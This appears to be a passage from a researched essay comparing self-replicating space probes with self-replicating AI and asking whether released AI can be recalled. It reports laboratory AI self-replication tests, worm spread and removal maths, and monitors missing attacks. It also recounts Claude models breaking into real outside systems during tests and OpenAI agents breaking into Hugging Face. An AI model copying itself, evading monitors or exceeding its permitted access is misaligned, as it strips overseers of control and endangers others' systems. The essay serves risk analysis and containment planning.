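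Wiley also compares probe replication to human cell division. A person's cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of probe copies needed to explore the galaxy, yet many people never get cancer. He therefore estimates that, even without careful engineering, the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

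Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call Wiley's comparison of copying a probe to dividing a cell incorrect, because each probe would probably have many parts that correspond to cells, as well as complex software. If copying one probe involved as many chances for error as 100,000 cell divisions, Wiley's advantage would disappear. The harm would also differ, since most cancers die with the patient but a runaway probe could keep spreading. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

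### What error correction does not cover

A checksum can confirm that a copy matches the original, but not that the original was safe. If engineers programmed a probe to leave inhabited planets alone but to recognise life only by oxygen in the air, every perfect copy would treat inhabited planets without oxygen as lifeless.

Even a simple probe design can behave in ways its makers did not foresee, without any mutation. Nicholson and Forgan simulated probes that copied themselves without error and always knew where all the others were going. Each probe claimed the next star it would visit, and the others stayed away from that star. These rules led to unanticipated conflicts between probes, though the only result was that the last few stars took much longer to reach than necessary.

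A probe that learns is even harder to check. Hein and Baxter argue that a probe relying on training from our solar system would do badly in a very different environment. To cope, it would have to adapt, and a checksum made before launch cannot verify that what it learns later is safe. Designers could require each new probe to start from the original instructions so that learned changes did not build up over generations, but a probe able to rewrite its own software might also remove that requirement.

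Wiley expects intelligence to solve the problem, because a probe much cleverer than a human should notice when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. He argues that if people cannot imagine a group of "brilliant and wise humans" running amok across the galaxy, they should not expect it of such probes. But by calling them "wise", he assumes what he needs to show, since a brilliant probe with bad aims could use its intelligence to evade the safeguards. In *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, the mathematician Martin Barlow suggests instead that it may be better to limit the probes' intelligence.

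Wiley's argument is also about civilisations at least a thousand years ahead of ours. He accepts that it is reasonable to fear runaway copying with present human technology, so his argument gives people today little reason to launch self-replicating probes.

The metallurgist Peter Marinko gives a different reason to think mutants would be rare. In *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), he points out that living things tolerate enormous copying error, whereas a probe needs bearings accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. Many random changes would therefore produce a machine that did not work. Engineers could make copying easier by accepting more errors and letting most offspring fail, but then, he says, they would have "seeded a biosphere" and could not tell what it would become.

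### Predators and limits on copying

Mutants might attack other probes instead of outgrowing them. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that predatory probes would evolve and slow the spread of the rest. Wiley replies that predators could rarely catch probes moving outwards at the same top speed, especially since predators would also have to stop to reproduce. Probes that stayed behind in explored systems would be easier to catch.

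The philosopher Kent Peacock expects ordinary hazards to limit the probes' spread too. In *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), he argues that the number of survivors falls as a power of the number of dangers they face. If it falls as the square, ten times as many dangers leave a hundredth as many survivors. He draws this pattern from fields such as scientific publishing and golf, so it is weak evidence about probes. Hazards and predators would not amount to a recall, because some probes would survive.

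Designers could instead limit copying from the start. Alex Ellery, a professor at Carleton University, proposes capping the number of replication cycles, according to Universe Today. *Prospect of Von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes the cap as modelled on biology, where most human cells can divide only a certain number of times. If each probe made two copies and the line ended after 20 generations, there would never be more than about 2 million probes. But a fault could disable the cap, just as one could disable a kill switch in seeded microbes.

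Barlow estimates that exploring the whole galaxy would take about 1,000 generations, so a cap on generations high enough to allow this would still permit vast numbers of probes. He suggests sending scouts that cannot reproduce to most stars and self-replicating probes only to the interesting ones. This could cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000.

### Sending a stop signal

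Suppose the makers change their minds d years after launch and send an order to stop. The probe travels at speed v and the order at the speed of light, c. After t years the probe has gone a distance vt and the order has gone c(t − d). The order arrives when these distances are equal, which gives

t = d / (1 − v/c).

The table shows when an order sent 50 years after launch would reach a probe that never slowed down.

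| Probe's speed | Years from launch until the order arrives | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 50.5 | 0.5 light years |
| 10% of light speed | 55.6 | 5.6 light years |
| 50% of light speed | 100 | 50 light years |
| 90% of light speed | 500 | 450 light years |

Distance delays a recall but does not prevent it. If the makers sent a recall order 50 years after launch to a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed, the order would reach it in 5.6 years. A reply would take another 5.6 years, so about 61 years after launch the makers would know whether the order had worked.

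An order from Earth could still overtake slow probes that copy themselves. Barlow assumes the probes travel at 1 per cent of light speed, cover up to 100 light years at a time and spend 1,000 years building the next generation. After a million years, the edge of the explored region would be about 9,100 light years away. An order sent then would reach it in about 9,200 years, less than the 11,000 years each generation takes to travel and build.

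An order to stop would still have to reach the probes. In Barlow's scheme, each colony of machines communicates with the one that sent it, so an order to the outermost colonies would pass through about 90 links. If each link worked 99.9 per cent of the time, about 9 per cent of such chains would fail. Messages could take other routes, but the makers would still depend on their own probes to relay the order.

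Barlow also proposes that the colonies stop building probes if Earth does not reply. Every 100 years, the first colonies would send Earth the question "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would tell the later colonies to build no more probes. This would help if humanity died out or lost interest, but it would not stop a colony that no longer followed such orders. Barlow warns that the ability to receive software updates would also make the colonies more vulnerable to computer viruses.

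If a probe did not carry out the order, its makers would have to send an interceptor to disable it. An interceptor traveling at the same speed could not catch the probe in flight, but could reach it once it stopped. One of Freitas's probes would need about 1,000 years after arrival to produce its first copy, so even an interceptor launched 900 years after the probe could get there in time.

That works only if the makers know where the probe is. To send an order over such distances, they would probably also need to aim a narrow beam at it. So a probe that changed course and stopped transmitting could escape both the signal and the interceptor. Distance matters far less on Earth's networks, but a copy that ignores orders or that nobody can find would be a problem there too.

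Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calls full self-replication "a strong and dangerous requirement" and prefers probes that each produce only two or three more. There could still be up to a billion of these probes within a few million years. Ivliev assumes that the civilisation that launched them could shut down every one, but Sagan and Newman's argument gives reason to doubt this.

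### How near such probes are

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials in space. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a small probe based on current and near-term technology and estimated that it could reproduce 70 per cent of its mass. It would carry microchips and other electronics from Earth. They thought the design could be worthwhile for missions needing more than about a dozen probes.

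Researchers disagree about how hard the rest would be. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) is optimistic. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the Moon and asteroids together could supply all the materials a machine needs to copy itself. It proposes 20-tonne factory modules that would each need two megawatts of nuclear power.

In 2020, Borgue and Hein saw the immaturity of AI as a main obstacle to self-replicating probes. AI has improved much since then, and recent doubts are more about materials. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Marinko points out that factories on Earth use gravity, water and air to separate useful elements from rock, and an asteroid offers little such help. Metal furnaces also need heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. An interstellar probe might also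 have to last tens of thousands of years, but engineers have only about 50 years of experience with machines in deep space.

Readers persuaded Marinko to soften some of these objections. He accepted that carbon is plentiful in space and that magnetic fields could hold some molten metals without a container. One reader with industry experience thought the furnace problem might take a decade or two to solve. But they agreed that making microchips was the hardest part, and Marinko had no solution. A probe that copies 70 per cent of itself may therefore be fairly close, but there is no reliable estimate of when one could copy all of itself.

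The missing 30 per cent is also a safeguard. If a probe leaves Earth with 1,000 spare sets of chips, it and its descendants can build at most 1,000 working copies, even if their software goes badly wrong. If the probes became able to make their own chips, that limit would no longer apply.

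## How far AI systems can copy themselves

A self-replicating probe would have to make its own microchips, but a self-copying program can use computers that people have already built. AI systems have copied themselves between such computers in laboratory tests. Outside the laboratory, self-replicating AI still seemed hypothetical in October 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reported that month that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that none had yet fully escaped.

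### Three kinds of AI replicator

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, have existed for decades. One called Mirai spread through cameras, routers and other home devices in 2016. An AI replicator resembles a worm but also needs a model to run. It can carry the model's weights, download open weights on each new machine, or rely on a model that a company hosts.

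| Replicator | What it copies to a new machine | What it needs to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Carries its own weights | The weights and a program to run them, usually several gigabytes or more | Enough memory and processing power to run the model |
| Downloads open weights | A small program | The same hardware, and a public copy of the weights |
| Text-file agent | Instructions and notes, about 50 kilobytes | Almost any computer, and access to a hosted model |

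The size of the weights limits where the first two can be stored and run. Engineers often compress a model by storing each parameter, one of the numbers in its weights, in four bits, or half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up at least 4 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer in about five minutes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. A model of that size would take up 2.5 terabytes, need more than two days to transfer over the same connection, and require a data centre to run.

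Agent programs such as OpenClaw keep their instructions and memory in a few short text files, which together are about 80,000 times smaller than the 4-gigabyte model. Copying these files is enough to start another agent with the same aims. But the model that powers the agent runs on a company's computers, and someone has to hold an account there and usually pay for it. If the company closes the account, the agent stops working. A thousand such agents might all depend on one company. An agent could avoid this dependence by switching to an open-weight model, but it would need much better hardware.

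### From separate skills to complete copies

Early tests covered only parts of self-replication. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could start working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent, but on a computer the researchers had given them. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills that self-replication requires. The institute found that leading models had many of these skills but could not yet replicate in a way that posed a credible threat.

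In Palisade Research's experiments of May 2026, one of Anthropic's models succeeded in 81 per cent of its attempts to replicate. The researchers had told the models to do this, and had given the target machines powerful processors and weaknesses that a competent administrator would have fixed. In a laboratory study in June, AI agents also spread model weights across a cluster of machines with powerful processors.

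Few people own machines like those. Data centres have many, but they also have staff who might notice an intrusion. If AI could replicate only on such hardware, there would be few places where it could run, just as there are few places on Mars where Earth microbes could live.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They based this on several experiments, each of which tested part of the claim.

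One experiment tested whether a capable model could run on cheap hardware. The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model they chose, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment did not show that an AI could have taken them over.

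Another experiment tested whether a small model could get an AI running on hardware it had not seen before. An ordinary worm often fails on an unfamiliar device because its code is fixed. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, installed a different model of similar size on 8 of 9 types of hardware, from a small hobbyist board to a powerful gaming graphics card.

The small model also did better with notes from earlier attempts. Its success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article. Each later generation was a new run that the researchers' software started with the old notes, not a descendant that had spread to another device. Giving the small model access to a much stronger one made no difference, apparently because it could not produce useful questions.

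To guard against mutation in space probes, Wiley proposed using a checksum to confirm that each probe's instructions matched its parent's. In this experiment, the notes changed how later runs behaved, but the weights stayed the same, so a checksum of the weights would have found nothing wrong. An AI replicator can therefore adapt without any copying error. The change in this test was only an improvement at an assigned task, but the same checksum would also miss a harmful change in the notes.

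The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices on a network closed off from the internet. The researchers placed a worm on one and told it to spread. Among the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could direct the whole process, including setting up a working model on each new machine. With GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

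The machines had no login, so the experiment did not test whether the worm could get past a password. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 copied a weaker model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, onto each machine, and the worm still depended on a model hosted elsewhere, as a text-file agent does.

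This falls short of self-replication, because a copy of Llama on the eighth machine could not have continued the spread if someone had switched off the server running GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this, saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

### From single steps to steady growth

Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The reliability of each step strongly affects whether a replicator spreads or dies out.

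Suppose that making a copy takes four steps and that a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of attempts. If each copy makes three attempts before someone removes it, it leaves an average of 1.2 new copies, and the population grows. If the model gets each step right only 60 per cent of the time, it completes 13 per cent of attempts, each copy leaves an average of 0.4, and the population soon dies out. A moderate improvement in skill can therefore turn a population that dies out into one that grows, and testing the steps separately might give little warning of the change.

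Even a successful worm of this kind would probably spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If the number doubled every three days, a worm that started on one device would reach 2 million in about nine weeks.

That is roughly the size of Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices that at its peak included more than 2 million machines, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that an AI worm with as many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, using 15 devices for each copy. Together, the copies would produce about as much text as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. The network would be widely scattered but have far less computing power than a single large data centre.

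Zhou and Freeman also roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think replicators that carry their own weights might become possible soon afterwards. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

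The timing of "soon afterwards" depends on the hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, which is too large for a TV box. A worm would have to take over a group of boxes and keep them working together, and none of the published experiments tested that. A gaming computer with a good graphics card could hold the whole model by itself. The earliest replicators that carry their own weights may therefore be more likely to run on powerful home computers than on devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens.

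### The sceptics' objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the eight-machine test was "engineered to succeed" and still did not show what Anthropic's headline suggested. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and deliberately left the machines open. The Dispute Index reports similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw the experiments more as a reminder to watch for when models become able to copy themselves.

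The objection that researchers told the AI to spread matters for accidental escape, because a system that can copy itself may never try to without instructions. It matters much less for a launch, because someone who wanted to release a replicator would also tell it to spread.

The missing logins are a more serious weakness in the evidence. The eight test machines were identical and all open, whereas a real worm would meet a mixture of devices, most of which might keep it out. In the earlier example, each copy of the worm left an average of 1.2 successors on open machines. If half its attempts met a device it could not enter, that average would fall to 0.6 and the worm would die out. Kimwolf shows that millions of real devices are poorly protected, but no published test measures how many real devices an AI could enter.

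Model size is another obstacle, because the models small enough to fit on cheap devices tend to be the least capable. Saxton tried a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights at home. The compressed file took up 768 megabytes, and the model wrote about 13 tokens per second, far faster than Anthropic's 15 TV boxes. It passed six of eight checks. It followed simple rules and worked out that "about a third" meant 33 per cent, but when Saxton asked for a light in the garage, which was not on its list of devices, it issued the command anyway. Saxton thought a version with 4 billion parameters would probably have done better, but it needed 3.6 gigabytes of memory and only 3 were free.

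Saxton tested only one model, for one evening, and was not testing replication. Still, the test illustrates the choice a replicator's builder would face between a small model that runs on almost any machine but makes elementary mistakes and a large one that few machines can run. The choice gets easier as small models improve, so Zhou and Freeman's forecast matters more than the speed of their TV boxes.

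Moving weights between machines also creates noticeable network traffic. 华尔街见闻 points out that a network operator could easily notice a TV box that suddenly began to move gigabytes of data. The same would be true of a replicator that downloaded its weights again on every machine. A text-file agent would produce far less traffic when it copied itself, but the company hosting its model would handle every request it made.

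Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) carries an Ars Technica report that fairly concludes that the difficulties Anthropic encountered temper its finding, but the results still raise concern. As of October, no one had shown that a replicator could persist on ordinary household devices. But AI systems could already make working copies of themselves in most attempts on powerful machines with known weaknesses, and anyone planning a launch could look for such machines.

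### Accidental breakouts in 2026

Some AI systems have reached the outside world without anyone deciding to release them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

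These cases resemble forward contamination more closely than a launch does. Anthropic meant to measure its models' hacking skills but accidentally let some of their attacks reach real targets.

The comparison is weaker for behaviour. A spore does not respond to the mission's purpose, so engineers can treat it as a passive contaminant. The Claude models were pursuing a task, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Designers of AI containment therefore have to consider what the AI will do if containment fails, as well as how likely failure is.

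The incidents also did not amount to contamination in COSPAR's 1969 sense, which required reproduction as well as arrival. Claude's actions reached real systems, but Anthropic did not report that the models had set up copies of themselves there. In the replication experiments, AI systems did copy themselves, but only onto machines that researchers had prepared. In an accidental release of self-replicating AI, the AI would both reach real systems and copy itself onto them.

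After finding one of the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The rate of four in 481 million is not comparable to COSPAR's limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking, where a model had little reason to attack anything.

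All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. A shared fault like this can undermine a risk budget that treats each test as independent, much as one contaminated clean room could affect every spacecraft assembled in it. Four breakouts would be almost impossible in 100 independent tests that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of one, but a single mistake in network settings used by all 100 could expose every test.

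## Can released AI be recalled?

Unlike a microbe, a released AI runs on computers that people own, and they can close its accounts, fix the security weaknesses it uses to spread, or cut its power. These measures would probably stop a replicator that depends on one company's model or on large data centres, but probably not one that has its own copy of its weights and has already spread to ordinary computers in many countries.

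### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a hosted model | A provider that can find the copies' accounts | Text-file agents, unless they can switch to another model |
| Patching | A known weakness, and owners who install the fix | Further spread through that weakness, but not copies already running |
| Stop command | Copies that receive the command and carry it out | Any replicator with a working stop function |
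| Seizing servers | Central servers within reach of the courts | Replicators that get their orders, model or weights from those servers |
| Cutting off computing power or networks | Knowledge of where the copies are, and authority over the machines | Any replicator there, along with everything else that uses the same machines |

The hard part of stopping text-file agents is finding the accounts they use. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents* that agents could steal access keys and run on other customers' accounts.

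AI companies have begun to build systems that catch dangerous agents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI now has an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent's reasoning suggests it is doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But monitors can miss many attacks. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

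Cutting off computing power is easiest in data centres. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, found no technological obstacle to restricting AI there, but judged that methods for restricting it on consumer computers had no working prototypes. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. These chips would stop when their authorisation lapsed, so nobody would have to find the copies of the AI running on them. The proposal would not affect chips that people already own.

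A developer can send a stop command without anyone's help, but most other recall methods depend on other people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how controls move beyond the deploying organisation's reach once an agent operates on the open internet. Keeping a promise to recall a replicator may therefore depend on thousands of strangers patching their computers.

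### Removing copies faster than they spread

A recall by any method succeeds only if people remove copies faster than the copies multiply. Mathematicians call this combination of copying and removal a birth-death process. If each copy makes new copies at an average rate λ and people remove each copy at an average rate μ, the population grows at the rate λ − μ.

Take an AI worm whose numbers double every three days while people remove 5 per cent of the copies a day. Its growth rate is ln 2 / 3, or 0.23 a day, so its copying rate is

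λ = 0.23 + 0.05 = 0.28 a day.

Even a growing population can die out by chance if it starts small. Let p be the probability that all the descendants of one copy eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to that copy is either that someone removes it or that it makes another copy, in which case the descendants of both must disappear. This gives

p = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × p²,

and the solution, when λ is greater than μ, is p = μ/λ. Here p is 0.05/0.28, or about 18 per cent. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all their lines die out is p¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. An accidental escape by a single copy might therefore end by luck, but someone who launched ten copies could not count on that.

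To be sure of clearing the worm, people would have to remove each copy at a rate above 0.28 a day, so that the average copy lasted less than about three and a half days. This is because a population is certain to die out if its members leave an average of one successor or fewer, a classical result that *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies to AI agents.

If people removed 40 per cent of copies a day, the population would shrink by only about 12 per cent a day, because the copies would keep replicating. Clearing a million copies would take about four months. Nine-tenths of them would be gone within three weeks, so the harm might fall long before the recall was complete. But if removal then fell back to 5 per cent a day, the remaining 100,000 copies would grow to a million again in ten days.

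Removal must also outpace copying in every place where copies can survive. If a refuge of 1,000 computers went uninspected and each computer sent one copy a month to the outside world, about 33 copies would arrive each day. Even with removal outside at 0.4 a day, the number of copies there would settle at about 280 instead of falling to zero.

Clearing one place at a time can even increase the number of copies. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives a mathematical example of two sets of rules that would each wipe out a population on their own, but make it double every generation when they alternate. A badly planned recall could have a similar effect. For example, each copy in a data centre might place two copies on home computers just before a clean-up of the data centres. The next week, each of those might place two copies back in data centres just before a clean-up of home computers.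 Each clean-up would remove every copy it targeted, yet the population would double every week.

The calculation so far assumes that each copy spreads at the same rate however many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka consider what happens if copies work together, so that a larger group is better at breaking into computers. In their model the population grows only above a critical size,

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β),

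where p_ref is the success rate of a test group of N_ref agents, p_crit is the success rate at which additions balance losses, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed in 10 per cent of attempts but need 20 per cent to keep their numbers up. With β at 0.035, a group of 16 would die out, but one of more than about 463 would grow.

Such a threshold would make recall easier in one respect, because defenders could push the population below it and let the rest decline. Faster removal also raises the threshold. If people removed copies twice as fast in Crawley and Tanaka's example, p_crit would be 40 per cent and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million. With a threshold, launching only a few copies would offer real protection, which it does not when copies spread independently. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model, and nobody has measured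 whether real agents have such a threshold or where it lies.

### The record of computer worms

Computer worms are the best evidence of how well people recall replicators in practice. The easiest to contain was WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 Windows computers in May 2017. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address within hours of the outbreak, and copies that could reach it shut down. This stopped most of the spread, although versions without the check appeared within days.

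A stop command worked less well against Mozi, a worm that appeared in 2019 and spread through routers, video recorders and other household devices. In late 2023 someone, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent infected devices a program that removed the worm and took its place. Mozi survived, although many people thought this had ended it. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the worm for ten months in 2025 and reported in *MoZombie* an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. An earlier study had counted about 17,000 in 2022, before the command.

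Mozi survived because it doesn't depend on a central server. Every infected device stores the worm and can pass it on, and the devices find one another through a shared network like those used for file-sharing. An AI replicator that carried its own weights could work the same way, though its files would be far larger. Mozi also never gained new methods of attack. Mohammed and colleagues found it still exploiting the same old weaknesses on devices whose owners had never fixed them.

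The Conficker worm spread even though defenders did most things right. It appeared in November 2008, after Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness it exploited. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then, a new version of the worm could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

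Each computer infected with Conficker looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day. A group of companies and researchers worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them. The group had to do this for every address, because the attackers needed only one to send new instructions. It made small mistakes twice in March 2009, and the attackers used them to update part of the network to a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day. Even so, the group largely cut Conficker off from its makers, who later abandoned it.

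Six years later, nearly a million computers still had the worm. Asghari and colleagues found that the number of infected machines in the typical country fell by only 37 per cent a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to clear. Several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of old Windows XP computers. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining users "might remain infected forever".

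The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that some organisations had cleaned the worm off their machines only to find them infected again after a restart. The group released a "vaccination" program to keep the worm from returning.

A fall of 37 per cent a year is about 0.13 per cent a day, while the AI worm in the example would have to be removed at a rate of more than 0.28 a day. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Conficker's is removals minus new infections. People also had little reason to hurry once Conficker could no longer receive orders, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers did not think removing it was worth the effort. A dangerous AI would get more attention. It would also be easier to notice, since running a model uses far more memory and processing power than an idle worm. But the owners of neglected devices might still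 be hard to reach.

### Why adaptation weakens patching

A patch can stop a worm that relies on one weakness. If 90 per cent of computers had the patch, the copying rate of the worm in the example would fall from 0.28 to 0.028 a day. That is below the removal rate of 0.05, so the worm would die out.

Now suppose an AI worm looks for whatever weakness each computer has. If there are ten possible weaknesses, and 90 per cent of computers have the patch for each, independently of the others, the chance that a computer has all ten patches is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. The other 65 per cent of computers are still open to attack. The copying rate falls only to about 0.18 a day, and the worm keeps spreading, with the number of copies doubling every five days instead of every three.

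This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a computer that lacks one patch often lacks many, so fewer machines would be vulnerable. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses and write patches. But a patch helps only after an owner installs it, and some household devices no longer receive patches. In Anthropic's tests, a small model could already set up another model on most kinds of hardware it had not seen before. A replicator with that ability and some skill at hacking would not depend on any one weakness, so defenders would have to find and remove its copies as well as fix the weaknesses.

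### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

Published weights are the clearest case of an AI release that people cannot undo, because taking a model off a website leaves every downloaded copy in place. A copy on a disconnected drive uses no electricity and sends no traffic, so nobody can detect it from outside. Each copy is also complete, so if 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it, any of the other ten could publish it again.

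Unlike the owner of a computer with a worm, someone who has downloaded a model usually wants to keep it. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people use it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that once powerful weights reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes "very challenging". They list two technical ways to limit the danger in advance: models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. In 2025 they rated both at the lowest level of readiness.

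Recalling a replicator built from published weights may still be possible, because people could find and remove its running copies even if the weights stayed available. However, someone else could then launch another. Cadotte shows that the total number of copies can keep growing even if every line of descent dies out, as long as new lines start often enough. At a removal rate of 0.4 a day, the worm in the example would settle at about 84 copies with ten new launches a day, or about 840 with a hundred.

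A particular set of weights may become less dangerous even though the files last. An old model may be able to break into fewer computers as owners patch or replace them, much as Conficker infections declined when people bought new computers. But people can give an old model better tools or train it further, so a developer cannot assume it will become harmless.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three options the United States might use at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer finds that none is likely to be reliable.

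One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding could reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. The computers in a data centre might therefore survive while the power grid failed, leaving people less able to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

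Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root name servers, which help computers translate website names into numerical addresses, have their headquarters in the United States. If all 12 shut down their servers, most attempts to look up a name would probably fail after about a day. But a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and connect without looking up names. Cutting the physical connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. This would slow the AI's spread without removing any copies, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

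The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. A "hunter/killer" program would spread from computer to computer and delete the rogue copies, while "digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. They would also be self-replicating AI, and might themselves be impossible to recall. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against them.

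These conclusions apply to an extreme case. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its machines and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which might be enough against a weaker replicator.

Officials might also lose time deciding what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many said that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so widely. The scenario assumed that spread, so the exercises are not evidence that it would happen, but they suggest that working out who was responsible could delay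 a response. During a ten-day delay, a worm that doubled every three days would grow tenfold.

### When recall is possible but extremely costly

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. It divides responses into three classes by severity. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The most severe shut down power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

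A recall of that last kind might do more harm than the AI it stopped. It would do little to justify a launch, even if it succeeded more than nine times in ten, as the earlier worked example required. Governments might also hesitate to order it until the threat was obvious, and by then there would be many more copies to remove.

Whether an AI launch is irreversible depends partly on what people have done beforehand. Gruetzemacher argues that security engineering could make recall possible, though extremely damaging, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. For example, people could have physical controls that shut down energy systems quickly and that no software can override. Stockpiles of food and medicine would make a shutdown less harmful, so officials would be more willing to order one. In planetary protection, by contrast, nothing people could build in advance would make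 Europa's ocean easy to sterilise.

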